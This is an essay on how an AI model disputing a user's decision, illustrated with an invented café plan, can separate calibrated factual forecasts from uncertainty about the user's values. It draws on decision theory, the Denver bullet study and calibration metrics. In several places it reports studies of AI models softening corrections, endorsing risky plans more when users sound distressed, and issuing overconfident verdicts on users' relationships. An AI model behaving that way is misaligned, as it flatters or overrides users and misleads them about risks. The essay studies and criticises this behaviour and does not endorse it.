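# Separating factual confidence from uncertainty about a user's values when an AI assistant disputes a decision

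## The two questions inside an objection

When an AI assistant disagrees with a decision its user is about to make, the disagreement usually rests on two beliefs. One is a forecast of what will probably happen if the user goes ahead. The other is a judgement about whether that outcome would be bad, given what the user cares about. The assistant can have good grounds for the forecast and hardly any for the judgement, but a reply such as "I think this is a mistake" doesn't distinguish between them.

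Suppose a user with a secure salary plans to spend their savings on opening a café. They show the assistant their budget for an empty shop near a station and ask, "Good idea?" The assistant compares the rent with the likely takings and estimates that the café will probably close within a few years and use up most of the savings. It answers that the plan is a mistake.

If the forecast is sound and the user hopes to retire early on the profits, the plan is a mistake by the user's own standards. But the user may have wanted for twenty years to run a place where the neighbours meet, and would mind losing the money less than never having tried. In that case, the plan might still make sense despite the same forecast. The assistant can't tell from the budget which of these goals the user has.

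Factual confidence is the probability that the assistant gives to a claim about the world or about a choice's consequences, such as the claim that the café will close. We can check it against what happens. The assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often such claims prove true, so that about eighty of a hundred claims given 80% come true. Normative uncertainty here means the assistant's uncertainty about whether the choice fits the user's own values. Much of it concerns trade-offs. The user presumably wants both security and a café, but the assistant doesn't know the value weight, a number *w* between 0 and 1 for how much one aim matters relative to the other.

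"This is a mistake" is a verdict, an overall judgement that the choice is right or wrong for this user. A verdict depends on both the facts and the user's values. A decision is preference-sensitive when well-informed people reasonably disagree about it because they value the outcomes differently. An assistant can acknowledge this with a value flag, a statement that the verdict depends on user values the assistant does not know well.

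Other researchers have made much the same distinction for other purposes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe, falsely, that the forest is degraded scrubland. Or it might leave the person's factual beliefs alone but pressure them into the view that economic need should override protecting nature, a view that isn't theirs. Correcting the facts would repair only the first harm. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents, separating missing facts, which the agent should look up, from preferences, which it should ask about.

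The subject here is uncertainty about this user's values. In moral philosophy, "normative uncertainty" usually has a wider meaning, which is uncertainty about what is right or good in general, such as how much the interests of animals count. An assistant could settle every question of that sort and still not know whether this user would rather be safe or own a café.

Uncertainty about a user's values also differs from subjectivity. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a rule of thumb from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behaviour. Under the same passage, the assistant should frame an opinion as inherently subjective rather than uncertain. That seems right for the assistant's taste in films. It fits the café less well, because whether the plan suits the user usually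 has at least a partial answer, which depends on what the user cares about and which the assistant doesn't know.

Sometimes the user doesn't know their own values either. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience, in which living through a choice can change the preferences by which a person would judge it. Running a shop for five years might change someone's preferences in this way. A better forecast of the shop's revenue would not remove this uncertainty, and the paper raises the concern that confident, actionable advice makes it look like uncertainty that more information could resolve.

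### Too soft on the facts, too sure of the verdict

An assistant that objects to the café can make two opposite mistakes. It can soften the facts, out of politeness or a wish not to push the user around, by writing that the first years "might be a little challenging" when it has estimated that the café will probably fail. Or it can be as confident in its verdict as in the facts, and write, "The numbers don't work, so you shouldn't do this." The first half of that sentence may be well supported, but the second half also depends on how much the financial risk matters to the user, which the user hasn't said.

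Softening is tempting because it makes conversation go more smoothly. A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a claim sound weaker. The scoring instructions in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) award points for hedges such as "I think", "might" and "it depends", on the ground that hedging reduces the other person's urge to argue. A reply earns these points whichever claims it hedges. For the café, it matters a great deal which claim the assistant hedges. "It depends on what you want" belongs with the verdict. If the assistant hedges the forecast in the same way, the user learns less about the rent than the assistant could have told them.

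Softening a correction can make it less effective even when the facts are settled. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven language models with requests for study materials or academic papers that contained a false statement, such as a wrong figure for the sunspot cycle. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, often indirectly, and 29.4% of all replies mixed the pushback with praise or confirmation. The researchers then showed selected replies to 300 people, who rated the false statement's accuracy before and after reading. English speakers judged the statement inaccurate in 28.7% of final ratings after reading only indirect pushback, and in 46.7% after reading an explicit refutation. Results for German speakers were similar.

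Blunt corrections did poorly too, probably partly because the replies averaged about 47 lines and only two or three of those lines contained the pushback. Chinese speakers were an exception to the pattern, since only replies that affirmed first and then pushed back indirectly significantly shifted their beliefs. Saying that a café will fail is also a forecast, so it calls for some "probably" that a statement about the sunspot cycle does not. The experiment is evidence against softening a correction more than the actual doubt justifies, at least for English and German readers.

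*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much closer to the café. One of its three invented users is an office worker who has run an online shop for three months, has made a profit in only one of them, about $370, and now wants to quit the office job and borrow money to expand. The researchers gave six commercial models the same facts over several turns, either flatly or with expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. Another model scored how strongly each reply endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100. Across the three scenarios, the average score rose from 18.6 for the flat version to 31.5 for the distressed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score changed the most, by 22.6 points, and only Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change.

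The score can't quite show that this is pure softening. It adds up encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone, and counts warnings about risk and money in reverse, so a rise could mean weaker warnings or only a warmer tone. The distressed messages also carry some information about values. Another of the invented users, who wants to write full time, mentions being able to breathe only when writing. An assistant might reasonably count that when considering what the plan is worth to this person, but it has no bearing on how long six months of savings will last. There is some evidence that models do explain risk less well in such conversations. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues (2025) that models are less likely to explain probabilities when users sound anxious or the scenario is more severe.

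Most of the evidence on overconfident verdicts comes from assistants that side with the user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) warns against "excessively confident verdicts" based on incomplete or one-sided accounts. One of its examples is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan sounds like the right call. An assistant that says "This is a mistake" makes the same error if it knows as little about the person.

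Sharma and colleagues looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. In one cluster of severe cases, the assistant passed moral judgement on people's relationships, labelling partners and prescribing break-ups without helping users clarify what they wanted from a relationship. Users handed value judgements to the assistant to a severe degree in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. The researchers did not detect any user who had demonstrably adopted a value judgement that was not their own, though they could only identify people who voiced regret in the same conversation. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got more approval than average, so user ratings are a poor guard against the error.

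The reply "Money might be tight, but it sounds like the right call" makes both mistakes, because its forecast is too vague and its verdict is too confident. A crude correction of one mistake would probably produce the other, since an assistant that learns to be less bossy by hedging everything will also hedge its forecast about the rent.

### Why people's personal questions matter

This matters because people also bring assistants questions without checkable answers. Anthropic examined a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in roughly 6%, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 26% were about careers and 11% about personal finance, so the café is an ordinary case.

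The fullest study of such questions is by Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*. By "oracle" they mean an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. They sorted users' messages by task and by whether the user asked the model to supply the judgement or to help with forming one. Applied to the café, their categories look like this:

| Task | Model as oracle | Model as help |
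|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Why can't I let go of this café idea?" | "What are common reasons for wanting to run a café?" |
| Judging | "Am I being irresponsible?" | "How might different people see a risk like this?" |
| Choosing | "Should I open it?" | "What are some ways to try the idea out first?" |
| Writing | "Write a message telling my partner." | "Here is my message, make it shorter." |

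A language model sorted about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. It agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. More than 90% of messages from people who wanted to understand or judge something used the assistant as an oracle, compared with a little under half of messages from people choosing what to do.

To study private use over time, the researchers also recruited 52 people in the United States who let the tool analyse their chat histories, about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among the personal questions, the oracle share rose steadily (a correlation with time of 0.80), with requests for decisions and interpretations growing most clearly. The trend is less certain across all messages. Oracle questions rose from 7.3% to 13.0% of the total, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the earliest period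 has just 82 messages from three people. The growth may also reflect changes in the models or in who was using them.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent way of using the model, and they tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with thinking. After seeing the analysis, 35 expressed surprise. When asked how they would like an assistant to respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. This is some reason to think that most of them would not choose a bare verdict, although they often ask for one.

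In a further experiment, 520 people discussed a real pending decision with a language model. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant. Oracle questions made up 20.0% of messages in the group told it was an AI and 11.1% in the other group. The gap was small and not significant in the opening messages, before the partner had replied, so the partner's manner of replying, which differed between the groups, may explain much of the difference.

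Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study of 1,015 people and found that oracle questions were more common among those whose chatbot constantly agreed with them (5.4%) or constantly challenged them (5.5%) than among those with a balanced one (4.4%). Users of the challenging chatbot also asked it for judgements increasingly often. Disagreeing with people therefore doesn't prevent them from treating the assistant as an authority.

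In the other result, from the 520-person experiment, participants who asked at least one oracle question moved further from their initial leaning than those who asked none (1.16 points against 0.89 on the study's scale). The researchers point out that the participants who asked questions may have been more open to persuasion from the start. The size of a shift also doesn't show whether it was undue influence, which is a change in the user's choice that comes from the assistant's authority or phrasing and not from reasons the user would accept on reflection. A user who reads the rent calculation, accepts it and gives up the café has changed their mind for a good reason.

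A value flag seems like a natural remedy because it marks the part of the objection that the assistant can't settle. Experiments to test whether it works have to measure two things. The first is whether the flag reduces undue influence, so that fewer people drop the café merely because the assistant disapproved. The second is whether people who read the flag still understand that the café will probably fail, or whether they take "it depends on your values" as a sign that the forecast was only an opinion too.

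## Splitting an objection into facts and values

An assistant can work out how much of its objection depends on the user's values by treating the decision as a calculation. Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) gives the example of someone who wants to skate on a frozen lake and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad, this person should skate, because the good outcome is more likely.

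Someone else could agree completely about the ice and still be right to stay on the bank if they would mind a soaking more than four times as much as they would enjoy the skating.

The café decision needs a longer calculation because opening the café would serve one of the user's aims and damage another. The assistant lists the options, which are opening the café and keeping the job, then the possible outcomes of each and their probabilities. It names the aims at stake and scores every outcome on each aim, from 0 for the worst result the user could realistically expect to 1 for the best. It then averages the scores for each option.

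None of this requires an opinion about which aim matters more. That question comes in at the end, when the assistant looks for the flip point, the value weight at which the two options come out equal. Opening the café is the better choice for the user on one side of that point, and keeping the job is better on the other.

### A café with a 60% chance of failing

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the café has a 60% chance of failure, where failure means closing within three years with most of the savings gone. The user has two aims, independent work and security, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.5, the user values going from the worst to the best result on independent work as much as going from the worst to the best on security.

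| Outcome | Probability | Independent work | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps the job | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Café survives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Café fails | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average for opening | | 0.76 | 0.30 |

A failed café still scores 0.6 on independence because the user would have had some time running it. Opening the café scores an average of 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 on independence and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 on security. Compared with keeping the job, opening gains 0.56 on independence and loses 0.50 on security. Opening is the better choice when 0.56*w* > 0.50(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 0.50/1.06 ≈ 0.47.

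Only the gain and the loss matter here. Jeffrey likewise observes that choosing between any two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences between utilities (numbers for how good each result is). The assistant has seen little besides a budget, but it doesn't have to judge how good the user's life would be overall.

The assistant can't learn much about *w* from the budget either. Suppose *w* could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, with every value equally likely. About 45% of that range is below 0.47, so there is about a 45% chance that opening the café is wrong for this user. That chance would be the same even if the assistant knew that the failure risk was exactly 60%. On these numbers, an assistant that called the plan a mistake would be wrong slightly more often than right.

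The error could also be large. If a user's *w* is 0.2, keeping the job scores 0.68 and opening the café scores 0.39. If it is 0.8, keeping the job scores 0.32 and opening the café scores 0.67. Users close to the flip point lose less from bad advice, because both options are about equally good for them.

A better forecast wouldn't help much. If the failure risk is 50%, the flip point falls to 0.43 and the chance that opening is wrong for the user is about 38%. If the risk is 70%, the flip point is 0.51 and the chance is about 52%. So even after an hour researching local rents and takings, an assistant's odds of reaching the right verdict would be not much better than even. It would gain more by learning, perhaps from a single question, that the user's *w* was at least 0.5, because opening would then be the better choice at a failure risk of 60%.

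Larger changes in the forecast do matter. If the café were certain to survive, the flip point would be 0.2, and opening would suit practically everyone in the assumed range. If it were certain to fail, the flip point would rise to 0.64, but opening would still suit about 27% of them.

These results depend on several assumptions unrelated to the rent, including the range for *w*. Somebody who has already drawn up a budget for a café probably cares about independence more than most people, so a range from 0.4 to 0.8 might describe them better. The chance that opening is wrong for them would then be only 18%.

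The scores also depend on the user's values. Another user might see closing the café as a humiliation that spoiled the whole experience, and score a failed café at 0.2 on independence instead of 0.6. This raises the flip point to 0.61. An assistant that chooses the 0.6 itself has already made a judgement about the user's values before it considers *w*.

Averaging the outcomes is an assumption too, because it gives a possible disaster no more weight than its probability. The user should also decide how cautious to be. Jeffrey discusses a much more cautious rule, minimax, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Under this rule, people choose the option with the least bad worst case. Jeffrey thinks minimax is far too pessimistic as a general rule but accepts that people are sometimes wise to be as cautious as possible. A user who judged the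 café only by its worst outcome would have a flip point of 0.64, as if failure were certain.

| Version of the case | Flip point | Chance that opening is wrong for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.47 | 45% |
| Failure risk of 50% | 0.43 | 38% |
| Failure risk of 70% | 0.51 | 52% |
| *w* between 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.47 | 18% |
| Failed café scores 0.2 on independence | 0.61 | 68% |
| User looks only at the worst outcome | 0.64 | 73% |

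In this example, reasonable changes to the values shift the result more than reasonable changes to the forecast. The assistant shouldn't tell the user there is "a 45% chance you're making a mistake", because that number comes from a made-up range. The calculation is more useful for finding out what the verdict depends on.

### When the user's values make no difference

Now suppose the rent is higher than almost any plausible takings, so the failure risk is 95%. The user also plans to borrow against their home. If the café failed, they would spend years paying off the debt in whatever job they could get, so a failed café scores only 0.3 on independence and 0 on security.

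Opening now averages about 0.34 on independence and 0.03 on security. Compared with keeping the job, the user gains about 0.14 on independence and loses 0.77 on security. The flip point is about 0.85, above the plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8. The assistant still doesn't know *w*, but keeping the job is better at every weight the user is likely to have. The assistant can therefore say that the plan is a mistake, without adding a value flag that would understate its confidence.

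This result requires both changes. With a failure risk of 95% and the original scores for a failed café, the flip point is about 0.62. With the worse scores and the original risk of 60%, it is about 0.60. In both cases, a fair number of plausible users would still be right to open the café. An assistant that added a value flag only when the failure risk was below some threshold would get some of these cases wrong, because it also has to consider what failure would mean for the user.

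The top of the range is also a guess. A user who says they would give up almost any security to work for themselves might have a *w* of 0.9, and at that weight even the second café is slightly better than the job. The assistant should then change its range. If the user gives no such sign, their *w* is probably lower, and the assistant has no reason to withhold its verdict.

### The Denver bullet study

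Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who studied human judgement, and his colleague Leonard Adelman described using a similar method in a real dispute in the journal *Science* in 1976. In 1974, the Denver police department had decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets because it thought they too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact, and claimed they would stop people more effectively and be less likely to ricochet.

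The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups were among those who objected. Opponents said the hollow-pointed bullets were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused worse injuries. The Denver Public Library holds a proposed law from 1974, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police*. There were public hearings, and both sides called on ballistics experts to support them.

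Most of the argument was about which bullet was better, a question that mixes facts and values, as "Good idea?" does for the café. Hammond and Adelman thought the policy makers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts, while the ballistics experts were making policy, which they weren't good at.

Hammond and Adelman first found out what the policy makers wanted from a bullet. The policy makers cared about how well it stopped a person, how likely it was to cause serious injury and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three considerations equally, combined the weights with the experts' ratings and found a bullet that did better than the existing one on all three. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police began to use it.

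Bystanders are mainly at risk from bullets that penetrate deeply, while a bullet's power to stop someone depends mainly on the width of the entry wound. One bullet could therefore be both safer for bystanders and better at stopping someone, which people arguing for or against the hollow-point as a whole could easily miss.

Equal weights are a value judgement too, and different weights might have led to a different choice among the new bullets. But the recommended bullet was better than the old one on every count, so it would have ranked higher under any weights. As with the café that had a 95% risk of failure, the city could reach a verdict on these two bullets without first agreeing on its values.

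This is a single case with no similar dispute for comparison, and the council's approval doesn't prove that the bullet was a good choice. But it does show that people can separate facts from values during a heated decision and get a usable answer. Adelman later drew the general lesson that policy makers should judge what ought to be, experts should judge what is or will be, and an explicit calculation should combine the two. Some medical guidelines make a similar split when they grade the evidence for a treatment separately from the recommendation to use it. Hammond and two co-authors argued in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

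Writing out the calculation also helps with disagreements that come from inconsistent judgment rather than from facts or values. In experiments published in 1976, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer asked people who weighed the same evidence by conflicting rules to agree on answers. Their rules became more alike over time, but they kept disagreeing because they applied their new rules inconsistently. An assistant might likewise call the café a mistake in one conversation and a reasonable gamble in another, given the same budget. If it has written down its scores, it's easier to see whether anything relevant has changed.

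Unlike the Denver experts, an assistant supplies both the ratings and the verdict, and nobody else in the conversation checks whether it has added weights of its own. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, describes Susan, a recruiter who uses software to recommend job applicants. She doesn't know exactly how the software weighs experience against education, or how it accounts for a commitment to diversity. Susan makes the final choice, but if it rests on values she has never endorsed, the decision is less her own. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, and it can arise even when the software's facts are all correct.

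Such weights can get into a system without anyone choosing them. Zeiser gives the example of a neural network that predicts which treatment doctors would choose for a breast cancer patient, based on other physicians' past decisions. Doctors can read its predictions as recommendations, but they can't easily tell which values those recommendations reflect. Something similar may happen when a language model responds that leaving a secure job is a mistake. It may have picked up from its training the weight a typical adviser puts on security, which this user may not share.

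### Do probabilities contain value judgements?

So far, the procedure has assumed that the assistant can estimate the failure risk without bringing in values. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether this is possible. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), pointed out that no evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

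Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk. It arises when an assistant says "The café will fail" without qualification. Suppose a false alarm would do the user harm *a*, and a missed warning would do harm *b*. If the assistant must predict either failure or success, it does the least harm on average by predicting failure whenever the probability of failure is above *a*/(*a* + *b*).

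The threshold for predicting failure is 20% if a missed warning is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 80% if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed warning. If the risk of failure is 60%, the assistant would tell a cautious user that the café will fail and an adventurous user that it won't, even if both had the same budget. The prediction would then depend on the user's values, even though it looks like a plain forecast.

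Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. If a scientist just declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the answer may be wrong for one of them. Always applying the doctor's standard wouldn't solve this, because it would be too strict for the vet. If both know the probability that the vaccine is safe, each can decide for their own case.

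Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 60% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 60%, which also requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account doesn't look much like science as we know it, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

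Rudner seems to be right that value judgements still influence the answer when an assistant reports a probability, but in the café case they influence it far less than they would a plain yes or no. Suppose one assistant is worried about discouraging the user and settles on a failure risk of 50%, while a more cautious one settles on 70%. As calculated above, this changes the chance that opening is wrong for the user from 38% to 52%. If the assistants could only say that the café would survive or that it would fail, and the user believed them, that chance would be either 0% or 73%.

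*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) suggests further ways to reduce this influence. Scientists can give a range instead of an exact probability, report what several models predict, or say that something is "unlikely" or "plausible". They can also state a conclusion that depends on explicit assumptions, including ones about values. For example, a scientist can say that a policy is advisable given certain goals without endorsing those goals.

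This last suggestion is especially useful for an assistant, which can say with confidence "If security matters much more to you than independence, you'd be better off keeping your job" even though it knows nothing about *w*. Betz also argues that findings full of moral assumptions would threaten the autonomy of the people who rely on them in private life. This reason for keeping facts free of other people's values applies directly to the café.

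Heather Douglas, whose objection Betz quotes, says that a statement of uncertainty also involves a judgement about whether it is accurate enough. In her view, deciding that the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter is always a moral judgement. For example, narrowing a range from "between 0% and 100%", which can't be wrong but is useless, to "between 50% and 70%" makes it useful but introduces a risk of error. How much of that risk to accept for a more useful answer depends partly on how bad the consequences of an error would be.

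Betz's model of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports its findings with carefully stated levels of uncertainty. A reply to him, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the panel can't avoid "translating" claims. An assistant also translates when it turns 60% into "probably". Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics have found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Hatchwell takes the other side in *Individual values and inductive risk*, using theories about rational belief to defend Jeffrey's reply.

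In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) takes a position in between, concluding that the argument doesn't completely refute the idea of value-free science, but that in some cases even a perfect scientist should use values that have nothing to do with evidence. The café is a fairly favourable case for Jeffrey because the person who hears the probability will also bear most of the consequences if it's wrong, and can ask how the assistant arrived at it. A government adviser whose report will affect millions of people can't rely on the readers being in that position.

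Some critics also worry that such careful advice leads to worse decisions, or that people ignore it because it is too nuanced. Betz notes that they offer no detailed empirical evidence but thinks the question deserves investigation. This concern is a reason for an assistant to keep its hedges few and precise. A user can act on "about 60%, and I'd be surprised if it were below 50%", but not on four sentences about the limits of forecasting.

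Values can also enter before the assistant makes any estimate. Zeiser considers a system that only labels a mole as "potentially cancerous" and leaves the patient and doctor to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. Its developers still had to choose what it should detect and which data to train it on, and those choices reflect values that its users may know nothing about. Zeiser adds that people can hardly avoid relying on others like this, since they also trust scientific studies and each other's word. Whether a decision is someone's own is therefore a matter of degree. The café owner doesn't have to check every assumption behind the 60%, but it would help them to know if, for example, it comes from figures for small restaurants in general and not for this street.

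### Words that describe and judge at once

The assistant's wording can turn even a good estimate into a verdict. Philosophers call a concept that both describes and evaluates something a "thick concept", a term Betz traces to Bernard Williams. Betz mentions Hilary Putnam as one of the philosophers who argue that such concepts tie factual and normative statements together inseparably.

"Reckless" is a word of this kind. "Opening this café would be reckless" means both that the risk is high and that the user shouldn't take it. A user might accept the 60% forecast but consider the risk worth taking. They would then disagree with "reckless" but not with the forecast, and the assistant's wording gives them no way to say which part they reject.

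A defender of Putnam's view could reply that "reckless" has no neutral definition. Taking a small risk of death is reckless to win a bet, but perhaps not to rescue a child. We have to know something about which risks are worth taking before we can tell which ones are reckless. This seems true, but the assistant only needs to replace the word in this case, not define it for every case. It can tell the user everything it knows about the risk by saying "There's about a 60% chance that the café will close within three years and use up most of your savings", and the user can decide whether that is too much.

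The value judgment in "fail" is harder to notice. Suppose the café closes after two and a half years but was exactly the kind of meeting place the user wanted while it was open. Whether it failed depends on what it was for. "Close within three years" avoids this problem and makes the forecast easier to check. The assistant can still use "fail" as shorthand after defining it.

The same goes for "safe", "sensible", "affordable" and "throwing away your career". An assistant can use such words, and a reply without any of them would sound strange. They become a problem when they are the only description of the risk that the user gets.

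### Which facts to mention

An assistant's choice of facts can bias a reply even after it replaces loaded words. In the original café case, it could say only that opening would lower the user's average score for security from 0.80 to 0.30, or only that opening would raise their score for independence from 0.20 to 0.76. Both statements are true, but they support opposite decisions. Leaving out an aim has much the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

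Scientists also have to choose what to study, and Rudner discusses the argument that this alone brings values into science. The standard answer was that scientists choose a problem before the scientific work begins, so the choice isn't part of the method. Rudner found the argument weak and relied instead on how serious a mistake could be. But the standard answer isn't much help when an assistant chooses which facts to mention. The user never sees the facts the assistant left out, so the choice directly affects what they know when they decide.

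Mentioning every fact doesn't work either, because the important ones can get lost in a long reply, as the corrections in *Pushback in a Haystack* probably did. As a rough guide, a fact is important enough to include if a realistic change in it would move the flip point a long way across the plausible range. The price of the coffee machine probably fails this test, but the user's situation after the café closed passes it, since the worse scores for a failed café moved the flip point from 0.47 to 0.60 even at the original failure risk.

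This guide only works for aims already on the assistant's list. If the user mainly wants to spend more time with their children, but the assistant has considered only independence and security, it will probably leave out the fact that cafés open early and at weekends, and it won't be able to detect the omission from the calculation. Hammond and Adelman dealt with this by finding out the policy makers' aims before asking the experts to rate anything. An assistant can likewise ask what the user hopes to get out of the café before deciding which facts are relevant.

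The assistant still has to make some value judgements about which facts to look up and when an estimate is good enough to report. But it can keep its opinion about the importance of security out of its estimate of whether the café will close, and for most decisions of this kind that is enough. A practical test is whether the user could replace the assistant's priorities with their own and reach the opposite verdict from the same reply. They could do this if told that the café has "a 60% chance of closing within three years", but if told only that the plan is reckless, they would first have to ask how big the risk is.

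## Stating the facts at their real strength

The café calculation assumed a 60% risk of failure. In practice, an assistant has to estimate that risk and then describe it in words that neither understate nor overstate it.

A sensible estimate starts from how often similar businesses close and adjusts for anything unusual, such as a high rent. The easiest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, and researchers call the answer verbalized confidence. The model generates this answer as text, like the rest of its reply. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence without learning how often people are right when they express it. That is a good reason to check the probabilities against outcomes, though they may still be informative.

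An alternative is repeated sampling, in which the same model answers a question several times and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence. This measures how consistent the model is, so a model with a mistaken idea about restaurant rents may repeat the mistake in every answer and appear confident. Sampling can also mislead when the model makes no mistake. If it correctly puts the risk of the café closing at 60%, it might answer "yes" every time it is asked whether the café will close, because that is the more likely outcome, and ten matching answers would look like certainty. For forecasts, it makes more sense to ask for a probability each time and see how much the probabilities vary.

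*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalized confidence with agreement among three extra samples on 99 trivia questions. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, verbalized confidence was higher for the right answer about 96% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. The figures for agreement were only 77% and 79%. All three extra samples matched the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These error counts are small, but they fit the worry about repeated mistakes.

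Stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked about confidence in different ways, such as by asking for the probability of being wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. An assistant that says "60%" could easily have said "55%" if the user had asked differently, which is one reason to give a range.

Most replies use words like "probably" instead of numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested how well nine models turn probabilities into words by showing them sets of simulated probabilities and having them choose from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of whether stronger phrases went with higher probabilities, and the next best model scored 0.78.

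The models did much worse when they had to describe how certain the estimate itself was. None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. They kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data looked like. A different measure of spread raises GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, which is still far below its score for likelihood. Giving the models the summary figures directly didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words. A strong model will probably find a reasonable word for 60%, but the user may not be able to tell from its wording whether the plausible range is 55% to 65% or 30% to 90%, so it's safer to state the range in numbers.

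### Measuring calibration

A single café can't show whether a 60% forecast was right, because it either closes or stays open. Researchers need many forecasts. They sort them into bands by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share that came true. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each band counting in proportion to its number of forecasts:

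ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |average confidence in band *b* − share true in band *b*|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of forecasts in the band and *N* is the total.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. They later excluded 13 that were already solved or badly formulated. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

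| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 | 23.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 | 12.4 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 | 10.7 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 | 4.1 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 | 1.0 |

The first band contributes 42/87 × 47.7 ≈ 23.0 points, and the contributions add up to about 51 points, or an ECE of 0.51, which is very large. Yet the model's estimates gave some indication of which problems it would solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. Similarly, an assistant could help rank three possible café sites while being badly wrong about the risk at each.

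A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful forecast either. If 60% of new cafés closed within three years, an assistant could tell every owner "60%" and get a perfect ECE of zero without reading any of their budgets. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasts that distinguish strong plans from weak ones score lower.

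The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the risk is 60%, an assistant that reports 60% has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Softening the forecast to 40% raises the expected penalty to 0.28, and exaggerating it to 90% raises it to 0.33.

### How well current models do

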